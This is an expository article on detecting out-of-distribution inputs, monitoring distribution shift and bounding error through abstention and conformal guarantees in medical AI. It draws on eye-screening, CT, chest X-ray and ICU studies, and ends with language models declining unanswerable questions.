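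Errors have more immediate consequences when a machine acts on a model's output. In *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection for safer robotically guided retinal microsurgery*, Jungo, Doorenbos and colleagues (2023) studied a robot that moves a needle towards the retina while a model estimates the remaining distance from a stream of scans. They recorded scans from four pig eyes and fitted a Mahalanobis detector to 334 clean ones. They then corrupted up to 90% of 2,000 test scans with noise, stripes and six other faults, and removed the same number of scans, starting with the most unfamiliar. The distance error on the remaining scans stayed almost constant, however many scans had been corrupted. When they instead removed the scans with the least certain distance estimates, the error was larger than if they had removed none. The test was easier than real surgery, where nobody knows in advance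 how many scans are bad.

Jungo and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognize four of the eight artificial faults. It matched the Mahalanobis detector when the test included those four, but did worse on the faults it had not been trained on, and clearly worse on 258 scans with real corruption. If the eye-screening company trained a detector only on photographs that it had blurred itself, the detector could likewise do worse on other faults, including real ones.

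### A good detector of outsiders can be a poor detector of errors

Some images are of the type a model was trained on but contain something absent from its training data. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations. They then added images with rulers or annotations and measured how well each of 16 scores detected these images and how well it detected wrong diagnoses. The table gives the AUROC for the highest class probability and for a version of the Mahalanobis distance that combines several layers of the network.

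| Images and network | Highest probability: artefacts | Highest probability: errors | Distance: artefacts | Distance: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet18 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Breast, ResNet18 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Breast, VGG16 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.52 |

The distance was much better than the other score at detecting the artefacts and worse at detecting errors in all four settings. Neither score was good at detecting errors. The highest AUROC among the 16 methods was 0.71, from a method whose settings were tuned on the images with artefacts.

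To see how the artefacts affected the diagnoses, Anthony and Kamnitsas edited the artefacts out of all 478 images and ran the networks again. Some artefacts had made a network more confident, and some diagnoses were correct only when the artefact was present. These diagnoses count as successes in a test of error detection, although they would fail if rulers stopped coinciding with the right answer. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both kinds of score. When they rejected images that failed on either score, the remaining answers were more accurate and depended less on artefacts, but the system answered fewer cases.

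### New equipment and new hospitals

The same conflict appears when the scanner changes. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that identifies which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. They trained 160 networks, five for each combination of eight uncertainty methods and four tasks. The tasks were to identify the body part, the scanner, the image type and the mother's weight group. Accuracy on body parts fell when the images came from another site, and fell further when they came from African clinics with less advanced scanners.

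Networks trained to recognize scanners were the best at detecting images from both new sources. But when the team used those networks' scores to decide when the body-part model should abstain, the model's remaining answers were less accurate than when the team used scores from networks trained on body parts. One likely reason is that many images from a new scanner are still easy to read. Wong and colleagues recommend using a detector that recognizes new sources to find out whether the data have changed, and one that recognizes likely errors to decide which cases a doctor should read. A clinic that acquires a new camera may need both kinds of detector.

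Confidence has its own problem at a new clinic. Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*, trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy on photographs from the United States and tested them on photographs from India, where the patients, cameras and image quality all differed. As the system passed more of the least certain photographs to a doctor, the standard network's AUROC on the rest fell instead of rising:

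| Share of Indian photographs passed to a doctor | AUROC on the rest |
|---|---|
| None | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.91 |
| 70% | 0.82 |

The cause was a group of photographs of healthy Indian eyes that the network confidently labelled as diseased, some with more confidence than it had in any of its correct "healthy" answers. The system kept these photographs while referring less certain ones, so they made up a growing share of what remained. Accuracy suffered less than AUROC. It averaged 0.90 across all referral rates, compared with 0.86 when the network answered everything. Abstention still reduced errors overall, but by less than on American photographs, where accuracy rose from 0.89 to 0.95.

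Srivastava and colleagues found similar failures on chest X-rays. Two established remedies, pre-training on unlabelled eye photographs and measuring uncertainty over repeated runs, did not prevent the decline on the Indian photographs, even when combined. After pre-training, the network separated Indian from American photographs more sharply than diseased from healthy eyes. New combinations of training and referral methods typically improved performance by about 10%. Several of these also train on unlabelled photographs from the new clinic, which a company would have to collect before the model was used there.

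Rabanser and Papernot tested selective prediction on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for cancer detection whose test images come from a different hospital than its training images. The change of hospital widened the gap between the system's accuracy and the accuracy that a perfect ranking of the cases would give. They conclude that under such shifts abstention no longer isolates the easy cases, and that a deployed system needs either a more robust ranking or a separate check for shift.

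Correcting for a different mix of diseases does not reliably repair the ranking either. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) applied such a correction to eight systems on two outside collections of eye photographs. On one collection, the correction brought the ranking closer to perfect for all eight systems. On the other, it moved the ranking further from perfect for six of the eight, even when the test covered only diseases the systems had learned.

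### Different patient groups

The intensive-care tests give the clearest comparison between a change of hospital and a change of patients. Azizmalayeri and colleagues treated patients from each database as outsiders to the other, then divided each database by patient characteristics. The table shows the AUROC of the best detector on each test and of the simplest network's highest class probability.

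| Familiar patients | Unfamiliar patients | Best detector | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| MIMIC-IV, cardiac unit | Other units | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| eICU, white | Other ethnicities | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| MIMIC-IV, over 70 | 70 or younger | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| eICU, over 70 | 70 or younger | 0.52 | 0.46 |

These figures overstate the performance a hospital could expect, because it would have to choose one detector in advance. The detector that perfectly separated MIMIC-IV patients from eICU patients scored only 0.32 on the test between hospital units. Even the best detector, chosen after the results were known, could not reliably tell younger patients from older ones, although both databases record age.

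Zamzmi and colleagues' detector seems to have done better with children, but it may have recognized a new source of images rather than young patients. Trained on adult chest X-rays, it flagged 85.4% of children's X-rays and 14.9% of adults'. The children's X-rays came from a separate collection, so they could also have differed in equipment and processing. The detector flagged almost the same share, 85.2%, of X-rays from a hospital in Spain. The children also ranged from infants to 18-year-olds, and some of their X-rays closely resembled those of adults. The result provides little evidence about whether a detector would flag a 15-year-old's retinal photograph taken with the usual camera.

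In the doctoral thesis *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (University of Amsterdam), Azizmalayeri (2026) again found that existing methods detect obvious outsiders but are poor at detecting subtler shifts. Missing such patients can matter because predictions were worse for out-of-distribution patients both in a model used to compare the quality of intensive-care units and in one that predicts falls. Errors in the first model can also harm a hospital by giving an unfair rating to a unit that treats unusual patients.

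### Diseases absent from training

To test whether a detector recognizes a new disease, researchers need patients who differ from the training cases in little besides the disease. They can leave some diseases out of training and use those cases as outsiders. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) does this within each collection, so that familiar and unfamiliar images come from the same source. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses outsiders with a different diagnosis but the same type of scan or part of the body, and separately tests changes in equipment or population.

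*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, with 24 detectors tested on 14 datasets of tissue images, surgical video and brain scans. It found that the methods that do best on everyday pictures are unlikely to be the best on medical images, so a company cannot choose a detector from general benchmarks. The brain-scan model distinguished healthy people from people with Alzheimer's disease, and the unfamiliar diseases were strokes and large tumours. The study excluded scans with damage only outside the area the model examined, because a detector could not have detected it. The stroke and tumour scans came from different collections from the Alzheimer's scans, so a detector could succeed by recognizing the source rather than the disease, as with the children's X-rays.

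An earlier competition, the Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge, also included unseen conditions. Gutbrod and colleagues report that the entrants' performance varied so much between types of abnormality that no method was robust enough for immediate clinical use. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) warns that unfamiliarity scores may also confuse hard cases of familiar diseases with cases outside the validated population. The patient with the rare eye disease and a patient with unusual retinopathy might then get the same flag, and the doctor would have to consider both possibilities.

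### Detecting that the stream of patients has changed

Suppose the eye-screening model moves to a clinic where almost every photograph is of barely acceptable quality. The validation sample included such photographs, so none is unusual enough to be flagged by a detector that checks one case at a time. But they were a minority of that sample, so the model's average performance may be lower at the clinic. To detect the change in the mix of photographs, the company has to compare groups of them.

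Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, tested three ways of doing so on 130,486 retinal photographs. The best was to train a classifier to tell old photographs from new ones, then try it on photographs it had not seen. If it does better than chance, the two groups differ. The number of photographs it needed from each group depended on the change:

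| Change in the new group | For training | For testing | How often detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality too poor for the original group | 100 | about 50 | Always |
| Lower quality, within the original range | 500 | 500 | Always |
| Only patients with other diseases as well | 500 | 500 | Always |
| Only Latin American patients (the original majority) | 2,000 | 500 | Almost always |
| Only patients of one sex | 30,000 | 500 | 79% |

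A clinic that takes 100 photographs a day would need 300 days to collect 30,000. In this case the delay would do little harm, because the team's retinopathy model had a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 98% for both sexes. The model's sensitivity varied more between ethnic groups, from 50% to 79%, and the test detected a change to only African or only Asian patients every time with 500 training photographs. In most of these experiments, Koch and colleagues used a new group made up entirely of one kind of patient or photograph. When they just made low-quality photographs more common, the test detected small increases less often than large ones.

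When the new images do stand out individually, far fewer are enough. Zamzmi and colleagues adapted statistical process control, a set of methods that factories use to notice when a production line has drifted. They averaged the similarity scores of each day's images and compared two alarms. One sounds if a single day's average is more than three standard deviations from normal. The other, called *CUSUM*, adds up small deviations over time. If *x* is today's average, μ the normal average and *k* an allowance for ordinary variation, the running total for upward shifts is

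*S*_today = max(0, *S*_yesterday + *x* − μ − *k*)

and a matching total tracks downward shifts. The alarm sounds when a total passes a limit *h*. Common choices are half a standard deviation for *k* and four standard deviations for *h*. Suppose the daily average rises by one standard deviation and stays there. The total then grows by about half a standard deviation a day and passes the limit after eight or nine days. The single-day alarm would take about 44 days on average, because each day has only about a 2% chance of crossing its limit.

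The team simulated 60 days with 100 images a day. In the CT test, up to 1% of slices had the wrong orientation in the first month and 3% to 5% in the second. CUSUM raised the alarm two days after the change, after about 200 slices, six to ten of them wrongly oriented. The single-day alarm sounded on day 34 and rarely after that. In the chest X-ray test, CUSUM detected the share of wrong images rising to between 2% and 4% on the day it happened. It also quickly detected children's X-rays, but it had given false alarms before any arrived.

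This kind of alarm does not identify the cause. The FDA team point out that new patients, a new site or a change in image processing could all trigger it, so someone still has to investigate. The simulated streams also lack the weekly patterns and gradual equipment changes of a real hospital.

### How to read a flag

How often a detector's flags are right in a clinic depends on both its accuracy and how common out-of-scope cases are, so a benchmark score alone cannot predict it. Suppose a screening service receives 10,000 photographs, of which 200 (2%) are out of scope. A detector that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800 will make 190 correct flags and 490 false ones. Only 28% of its 680 flags are right, and it misses ten out-of-scope photographs.

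The 490 false flags result from the common practice of setting the threshold to accept 95% of familiar cases, and they would occur even if the detector caught every outsider. If 20% of the photographs were out of scope, the same detector would raise 2,300 flags, and 83% of them would be right. AUROC would be the same in both services because it does not depend on the proportion of outsiders.

Applied to 10,000 images of which 2% are out of scope, the rates that Zamzmi and colleagues measured for chest X-rays give these results:

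| Out-of-scope images | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not chest X-rays | 197 | 88 | 69% |
| Children's X-rays | 171 | 1,460 | 10% |
| Another hospital's X-rays | 170 | 1,705 | 9% |

Staff may start to ignore the detector's flags if they find that nine in ten are false. The clinic can raise the threshold, but the detector will then miss more of the cases it was meant to catch.

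A high share of correct flags can also be misleading. *SpatialUQ* (2026) used an uncertainty score to flag 1,091 chest X-rays, about 4% of a test set. The model had been wrong about 640 of them (59%), far more than would be expected in a random selection of the same size. But those 640 were only a tenth of the model's errors, so removing all the flagged X-rays would lower the error rate only from about 25% to about 24%.

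A clinic cannot estimate its own share of unfamiliar cases from these studies, because the researchers chose which unfamiliar cases to include and how many. In the test that used real corrupted scans from pig eyes, for example, those scans made up exactly half of the cases. Some studies also tuned their detectors on examples of unfamiliar cases, which a company would not have for a disease it had not thought of. The best available estimate would come from running the detector on the clinic's own patients for a while, without using its results in their care, and having experts review the flagged cases and a random sample of the others.

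Even a correct flag prevents harm only if the model would have been wrong. If the model would have misread 20% of the 190 out-of-scope photographs in the example, flagging them prevents at most 38 wrong readings, and staff must review 680 photographs to do so. Jungo and colleagues came closer than most to measuring a practical benefit, since an error in their distance estimates could injure an eye, but they used recordings from pig eyes and no robot acted on the estimates. The image studies used stored data, so they could not measure how often doctors who received flagged cases would have reached the right diagnosis, or how long patients would have waited for it.

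## Guarantees on error, and the assumptions they need

A test on stored data measures how well a detector recognizes the cases in that data from outside the validated population, but future outside cases may be different. Some methods come with a proof that a particular kind of error stays below a chosen level if certain assumptions hold. Most of these proofs limit the error only for patients from the same population as the reference data. A few allow any new population, but they need unlabelled cases from it and may let the system abstain on most of them.

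### Exchangeability and conformal p-values

The usual assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the data is equally likely (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). Independent draws from one population always meet this condition, but adding a patient from a different clinic usually violates it, because that patient differs from the others for reasons other than chance.

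*Conformal prediction* is a family of methods that turn this symmetry into a guarantee. Suppose the eye-screening company has an unfamiliarity score and 999 reference photographs from its validated population, none of which it used to develop the score. A new photograph arrives. Its conformal p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of reference cases at least as unusual) / (number of reference cases + 1)

If 12 of the 999 are at least as unusual as the new photograph, *p* = 13/1000 = 0.013. If the system flags every case with *p* of 0.05 or less, it flags the new photograph only when that photograph ranks among the 50 most unusual of the 1,000. An ordinary patient's photograph is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance of a false flag is 50/1000, or 5%, and ties can only lower that chance.

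This argument does not depend on the quality of the score. A random score would also flag 5% of insiders, but only 5% of outsiders. Most of the dogs that Li and colleagues' network could barely distinguish from cats would go unflagged without violating the guarantee.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that the 5% is also an average over many possible reference sets, while a company has only one. With 999 reference cases, the true rate of false flags lies between about 3.9% and 6.2% for nine companies in ten. With 99, the range is about 2% to 9%. Bates and colleagues derive a corrected p-value whose guarantee holds for the company's own reference set and for every threshold at once, with a probability the company chooses. The correction can make the detector miss more outsiders.

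A company may prefer to limit the share of flags that are false. Bates and colleagues prove that a standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, keeps this share within a chosen target on average when used with conformal p-values. For *m* patients and a target of *q*, it finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most *kq*/*m*, then flags the *k* patients with the smallest p-values. With 999 reference cases, no p-value can be below 0.001, so in a batch of 1,000 patients with a target of 10%, the procedure flags either nobody or at least ten people. It would need at least 9,999 reference cases to flag just one patient with a rare eye disease in that batch.

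Combining p-values to test whether a batch contains any outsiders is riskier. The p-values all depend on the same reference set, so they tend to be too low or too high together. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's test, a common method, has a false alarm rate of about 20.5% instead of the nominal 5% when the batch is three times as large as the reference set.

### From prediction sets to selective risk

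Conformal methods can also test possible answers. For each outcome, the system measures how badly that outcome fits the photograph and compares this with how badly the true outcomes fitted the reference photographs. This comparison gives a p-value, and the system keeps every outcome whose p-value is above 0.1. Under exchangeability, the resulting *prediction set* contains the true outcome for at least 90% of patients on average. The system can answer when the set holds exactly one outcome and abstain otherwise.

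Even if prediction sets omit the correct label for at most 10% of all patients, the error rate can be higher among patients who get a single answer. If the system keeps both "refer" and "no referral" for 600 of 1,000 patients, those sets can't be wrong because they contain both possible labels. All 100 permitted misses could then fall among the other 400 patients, an error rate of 25%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's threshold procedure limits the error rate on the cases a model answers, but only for the mix of cases in the held-out data. In the earlier reweighting example, the eye model's error rate rose from 7% to 11% at a clinic with more older patients, although its accuracy within each age group had not changed. An 8% limit proved for the old mix would not hold at that clinic.

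### Resetting the thresholds on local patients

A hospital can restore the guarantee by resetting the thresholds on its own labelled cases. Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, with a model that estimates the probability of a serious abnormality on a head CT scan. Their system calls a scan positive if this probability is above an upper threshold, calls it negative if the probability is below a lower one, and abstains in between. They wanted at least 90% of positive calls to be right (the *positive predictive value*, or PPV) and at least 95% of negative calls to be right (the *negative predictive value*, or NPV).

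They set the thresholds on 3,000 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital, using a statistical upper bound on the error rate. They then tested them on the other 6,122 scans in that collection, which had labels taken from routine radiology reports, and on 827 scans that a senior neuroradiologist had labelled with great care. These are the results for one of the three versions they tried:

| Test scans | PPV (target 90%) | NPV (target 95%) | Abstained |
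|---|---|---|---|
| Routine labels | 91.4% | 94.7% | 4.8% |
| Careful labels | 97.9% | 89.3% | 8.2% |

On the carefully labelled scans, almost 11% of negative calls were wrong, more than twice the permitted 5%. The team attributes this to routine reports missing some abnormalities, which made the scans used to set the thresholds seem to include fewer positives than they did. The guarantee therefore depends on accurate labels as well as representative patients.

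In the paper's main result, a single threshold with an NPV of 95% produced 233 false positives (45% of positive calls), while the system produced 8 (5%) and abstained on 14% of scans. These percentages imply that correct positive calls also fell, from about 285 to about 150, so the system no longer called many real abnormalities positive. The text links the 14% to the targets of 90% and 95%, but the paper's tables show lower abstention rates.

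Local thresholds were still needed. A neuroradiologist's hand-designed rule had a PPV of 92% on the carefully labelled scans but only 70% on the routine ones.

### Weighting old cases when the shift is known

A clinic without labelled local cases can reuse the company's if it knows how its patients differ. The weights that correct an accuracy estimate for a different mix of patients can also correct a conformal p-value, an extension that *ConfHit* (2026) credits to Tibshirani and colleagues in 2019. Each case counts by its weight:

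*p* = (weight of reference cases at least as unusual + weight of new case) / (weight of all reference cases + weight of new case)

Suppose the 999 reference photographs come from 800 younger patients and 199 older ones, with weights of 0.5 and 3 as in the reweighting example. The reference cases have a total weight of 997, and the new patient, who is older, adds 3. Of the 12 reference cases at least as unusual as the new one, ten are from older patients and two from younger ones. Then *p* = (30 + 1 + 3) / 1000 = 0.034, compared with 0.013 without weights. The weighted value is higher because the photograph is less surprising at a clinic with more older patients.

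To limit selective risk, the company would likewise count an error on an older patient as three errors and an error on a younger patient as half an error. Unequal weights make the sample less informative, and by a standard formula these 999 cases provide about as much information as 499 unweighted ones. As before, patients with the same recorded characteristics must have the same risk in both places. If the clinic has to estimate the weights, the guarantee is only approximate.

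The 15-year-old still has no finite weight. As the weight of a new case grows, *p* approaches 1, so the weighted test would never flag this patient as unusual. The same arithmetic is safer with prediction sets because every outcome stays in the set and the system abstains.

### Why abstention helps under arbitrary shift

Some theorems assume nothing about how the new population differs. For example, a disease might be present exactly when one measurement lies between two unknown limits. In the training data, patients at 3, 4 and 5 have the disease and patients at 1 and 8 do not, so the upper limit could be anywhere between 5 and 8. If every patient at a new clinic measures 6, a model that must answer could be wrong for all of them, and more training data at the old values would not help. A model that may abstain can decline at 6 and still answer at 4, where every pair of limits that fits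 the training data gives the same answer.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) built a general theory on this idea in *Beyond Perturbations*. In their framework, *PQ learning*, P is the training distribution and Q is the new one. The learner gets labelled cases from P and unlabelled cases from Q. It must produce a model and a rule for when to answer, such that

P_Q[answers and is wrong] ≤ ε and P_P[abstains] ≤ ε

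The theory assumes that the same true rule gives the right answer in both populations, and that this rule belongs to a known class, such as all intervals or all straight-line boundaries. Their algorithm, *Rejectron*, works as follows:

1. Fit a model from the class that makes no errors on the training cases.
2. Look for another rule in the class that agrees with the model on every training case but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the new cases, counting only cases the system still answers.
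3. If there is one, abstain wherever the two disagree, and return to step 2. If there isn't, stop.

Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the new cases, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When the search stops, the model is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the new cases it answers. Otherwise the true rule, which is in the class and agrees with every training label, would disagree with the model on more than that fraction, and the search would have continued. The algorithm never rejects a training case, so with enough training data it will reject few other cases from the same source.

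With *n* labelled cases, *n* unlabelled cases and a failure probability of δ, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the share of new cases answered wrongly is at most 2ε* and the share of familiar cases declined is at most ε*, where

ε* = √(8*d* ln(2*n*) / *n*) + 8 ln(16/δ) / *n*

Here *d* is the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible the class is. For a straight-line rule with nine inputs, *d* is 10. With 10,000 cases of each kind and δ = 0.05, the limit on errors is 57%, which is too high to be useful. With a million of each, it is 6.8%, and the limit on declined familiar cases is 3.4%. These are worst-case limits, but for some classes no method can do better than a constant multiple of √(*d*/*n*). Halving the error then takes about four times as many cases, compared with about twice as many when the population stays the same.

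The error here is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all new cases, including those the system declines. If the system answers for only 10% of patients at the new clinic, an error of 5% could mean that half of its answers are wrong. The theorem also sets no fixed limit on how many of the clinic's patients the system declines. At a clinic that treats only teenagers, the system could satisfy the theorem by declining everyone.

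Unlabelled cases from the new population are necessary because one kind of mistake may be common there. Goldwasser and colleagues trained SelectiveNet, a method that learns to abstain during training, on eight lower-case letters. When half of the test cases were capitals, it declined 46% of the cases and got 0.8% of its answers wrong. When the team replaced the capitals with thousands of slight variations of eight letters that another classifier had misread, SelectiveNet got 77% of its answers wrong. A simple version of the team's own approach kept errors low in both tests. It trained a classifier to tell the new cases from the training cases and rejected those that looked new.

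### Accepting or rejecting a whole population

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) introduced a coarser test in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*. The learner gets the same data as in PQ learning but makes one decision for the whole new population. With high probability, two conditions must hold:

- if it accepts, its model's error rate on the new population is at most ε;
- if the inputs in the new population have the same distribution as in training, it accepts.

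The test may therefore reject after even the slightest shift. One version compares the averages of the inputs, and of products of up to *k* inputs, between the training population and the new one. It rejects if any of these averages differ too much. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data, and the matching averages ensure that the polynomial's errors carry over to the new population.

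The weaker requirement is no easier to meet in general. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, without assumptions about the training distribution, any efficient population-level test can be turned into an efficient PQ learner. When the test rejects, it has distinguished the new population from the old using *m* cases. This yields a rule that can tell which population a single case came from slightly better than chance, by about 1/*m*. Combining many such rules divides the possible inputs into regions. In some regions the test accepts, and the system uses its predictions. In others almost every case comes from the new population, and the system abstains. The remaining regions contain almost no cases from the new population, so errors there matter little.

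Both approaches require a lot of computation. Rejectron must repeatedly find the rule with the fewest errors on a set of labelled cases, which is NP-hard even for some very simple classes of rules. Other algorithms can't avoid the difficulty entirely, because PQ learning of rules of the form "all of these features are present" is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory. The equivalence extends such barriers to population-level tests, even for straight-line boundaries. Klivans, Patel and colleagues got around this for straight-line boundaries by letting the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the new population.

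Another way is to assume that the training inputs follow a known distribution, such as a normal distribution or independent coin flips. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives PQ algorithms that work under this assumption. For one class of rules with *d* inputs, the running time falls from 2^O(*d*) to a polynomial in *d*. The algorithm looks for polynomials with much larger averages on the new cases than on the training cases, and declines the cases responsible. Some classes remain hard even when the training distribution is known. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that every population-level test takes time exponential in *d* for rules in which adding a feature never changes "yes" to "no". No one knows a formula for the distribution of retinal photographs, so none of these faster algorithms has a guarantee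 for the eye model.

Noisy labels weaken the guarantees further. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule in the class is wrong on 2% of cases in both populations, no learner can guarantee to keep both its errors and its rejections of familiar cases below 5%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove a limit on error that falls as the system is allowed to decline more familiar cases. If the best rule is wrong on 1% of cases in each population, the limit is about 21% when the system may decline 10% of familiar cases, and 5% when it may decline half.

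*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the approach to sequences of decisions. Its example is a self-driving car that learned on dry roads and meets a blizzard. The system compares its planned action with those of several validators, which are other policies that also fit the training data, and stops at the first disagreement. A few validators are enough because of exchangeability. If the expert's policy and *K* validators were drawn at random from the same set of policies, the chance that the expert would be the first to disagree with the system would be at most 1/(*K* + 1), or 5% for 19 validators. The full proof extends this to whichever policy the expert follows. The system needs recordings of the situations an expert met in the new environment, but not of the expert's actions.

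### Certificates for each new source of cases

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method for language models that choose from a list of options. Each known source of cases, or "regime", gets its own threshold for answering. The method tries thresholds from strict to lenient on labelled cases from that regime and stops when the upper bound on the error rate exceeds the target. If later cases from the regime are exchangeable with the labelled ones, the error rate among the answers stays within the target with a probability of at least 90%. There is no guarantee for regimes without labelled cases.

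The team first tested two sizes of Qwen3, an open language model, on nine kinds of shifted data that the certificates did not cover. Each model had three training runs, for 27 tests per model. With an error target of 10%, the new method exceeded the target in four tests with the smaller model and six with the larger. Conformal prediction sets, with the system answering only when the set held one option, exceeded it in 14 and nine tests, respectively. With a target of 5%, the new method never exceeded the target, but only because it answered 0% of the shifted cases with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger.

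In another test, the team removed the correct option from the list, so every remaining option was wrong. The method still answered about 60% of the time. The patient with the rare eye disease poses a similar problem.

The team then retrained the models as labelled batches arrived from new regimes, and used 160 labelled cases from each to set its threshold. The table shows the error rate among the answers and, in brackets, the share of cases answered. The target was again 10%.

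| Regime | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 11.6% (64.5%) | 4.7% (85.7%) |
| Banking questions | No answers | No answers |
| Financial news | 40% (1.2%) | 27.3% (7.3%) |
| Requests, half of them out of scope | 4.5% (44.5%) | 3.5% (67.0%) |

The certificate held in three of the eight combinations and failed in three, and in the other two the system answered no cases. This is weak evidence about how often such certificates fail, because it comes from one run per model and the 40% error rate reflects only two errors in five answers. But a guarantee with 90% confidence should fail less often than this, and Saeed and colleagues call certification on 160 cases fragile.

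A company also has to detect when a new regime begins. When only the mix of correct answers changed, monitors based on confidence or on unfamiliar inputs almost never detected it. A test on the mix of predicted answers detected the change in 95% of simulated streams with the smaller model and 99% with the larger, after about 36 cases.

### What each guarantee covers

PQ learning's guarantee covers the 15-year-old and the unfamiliar camera if the company has unlabelled photographs from the new clinic and the same signs mean disease there, though it may abstain on both. Its basic version assumes that the photograph determines the answer, which is false for the adult with borderline retinopathy and for a photograph so blurred that the signs are gone.

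The rare eye disease falls outside every guarantee, because "no referral for retinopathy" can still count as a correct answer.

| Guarantee | Data needed | What it limits | Test cases outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal p-value | Unlabelled cases from the validated population | Average share of familiar cases wrongly flagged | Blurred photo, 15-year-old, other camera and rare disease: it may miss them all |
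| Selective-risk threshold | Labelled cases from the population served | Error rate among all answers | Rare disease, and any kind of case missing from the labelled sample |
| Importance weighting | Labelled old cases and correct weights | Error rate among answers for the new mix | Blurred photo, 15-year-old, other camera and rare disease |
| PQ learning | Labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones | Share of new cases answered wrongly, and share of familiar cases declined | Rare disease, borderline retinopathy and severe blur |
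| Testable learning | Labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones | Error rate in the whole new population, if accepted | Rare disease; its noisy-label version covers borderline cases with a weaker limit |
| SHIFT-JEV | A labelled batch from each regime | Error rate among answers in that regime, with 90% confidence | Rare disease, and any case from a regime without a labelled batch |

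## Language models and questions outside their scope

Most of the guarantees above need reference cases from a known population. That population is much harder to describe for a *language model*, which takes in and produces text. The eye-screening company can list its cameras and its patients' ages, but the maker of a chat assistant cannot list every way a person might describe a problem. Two people asking about the same patient may use different languages or leave out different facts, and either difference can change the model's answer.

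Developers train language models on enormous collections of text and rarely publish the full contents, so outsiders cannot tell which questions are unlike anything in them. The collections may also include some test questions, and a model can then score well by reproducing text from its training. Facts also change after training ends, so an answer that was right during testing may be wrong a year later. SHIFT-JEV dealt with this by giving each known source of questions its own threshold, but it had no guarantee for questions from other sources.

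### Four reasons to decline

A language model may need to decline for any of these reasons:

- **The question lacks needed information.** Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of an owner who asks how much of a drug to give a dog, when the prescription is per kilogram and the question omits the dog's weight.
- **The model lacks the knowledge.** The question has an answer, but the model cannot produce it reliably.
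- **The task is outside the declared use.** *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes an assistant on a clinical research platform that is meant only for questions about the software. A user might still ask it to recommend a treatment, and even a correct recommendation could breach the rules.
- **The request is harmful.** This depends on what the answer could be used for, and not on whether it would be accurate, so it is a separate subject.

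Suppose the eye-screening company replaces its classifier with a model that reads photographs and describes its findings in words. The blurred photo and the photo of borderline retinopathy both lack the information needed to decide whether the patient needs a specialist. The 15-year-old is outside the declared use, however well the model reads the photograph. So is the adult photographed with another camera, if the company has declared which cameras are suitable. The case of the rare eye disease changes the most, because the classifier had no output for it. A language model can name any disease, but it may not recognize this one.

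### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of whether models decline questions they cannot answer. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. The questions are unanswerable for six reasons: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the answer may have changed since training, the answer is a matter of opinion, the background lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear.

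The main measure is *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Both saying "I don't know" and pointing out what is missing count as abstaining. *Precision*, the share of abstentions that were justified, was generally high. A smaller language model judged whether each response was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Larger models did no better. Llama 3.1 had almost the same average recall with 405 billion parameters (adjustable weights) as with 8 billion.

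The team then compared two *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, including on mathematics and science questions, but improved accuracy on answerable questions. When the team let one of the reasoning models write out more steps, its accuracy rose further while its abstention stayed the same or fell. Results were mixed when the team varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1.

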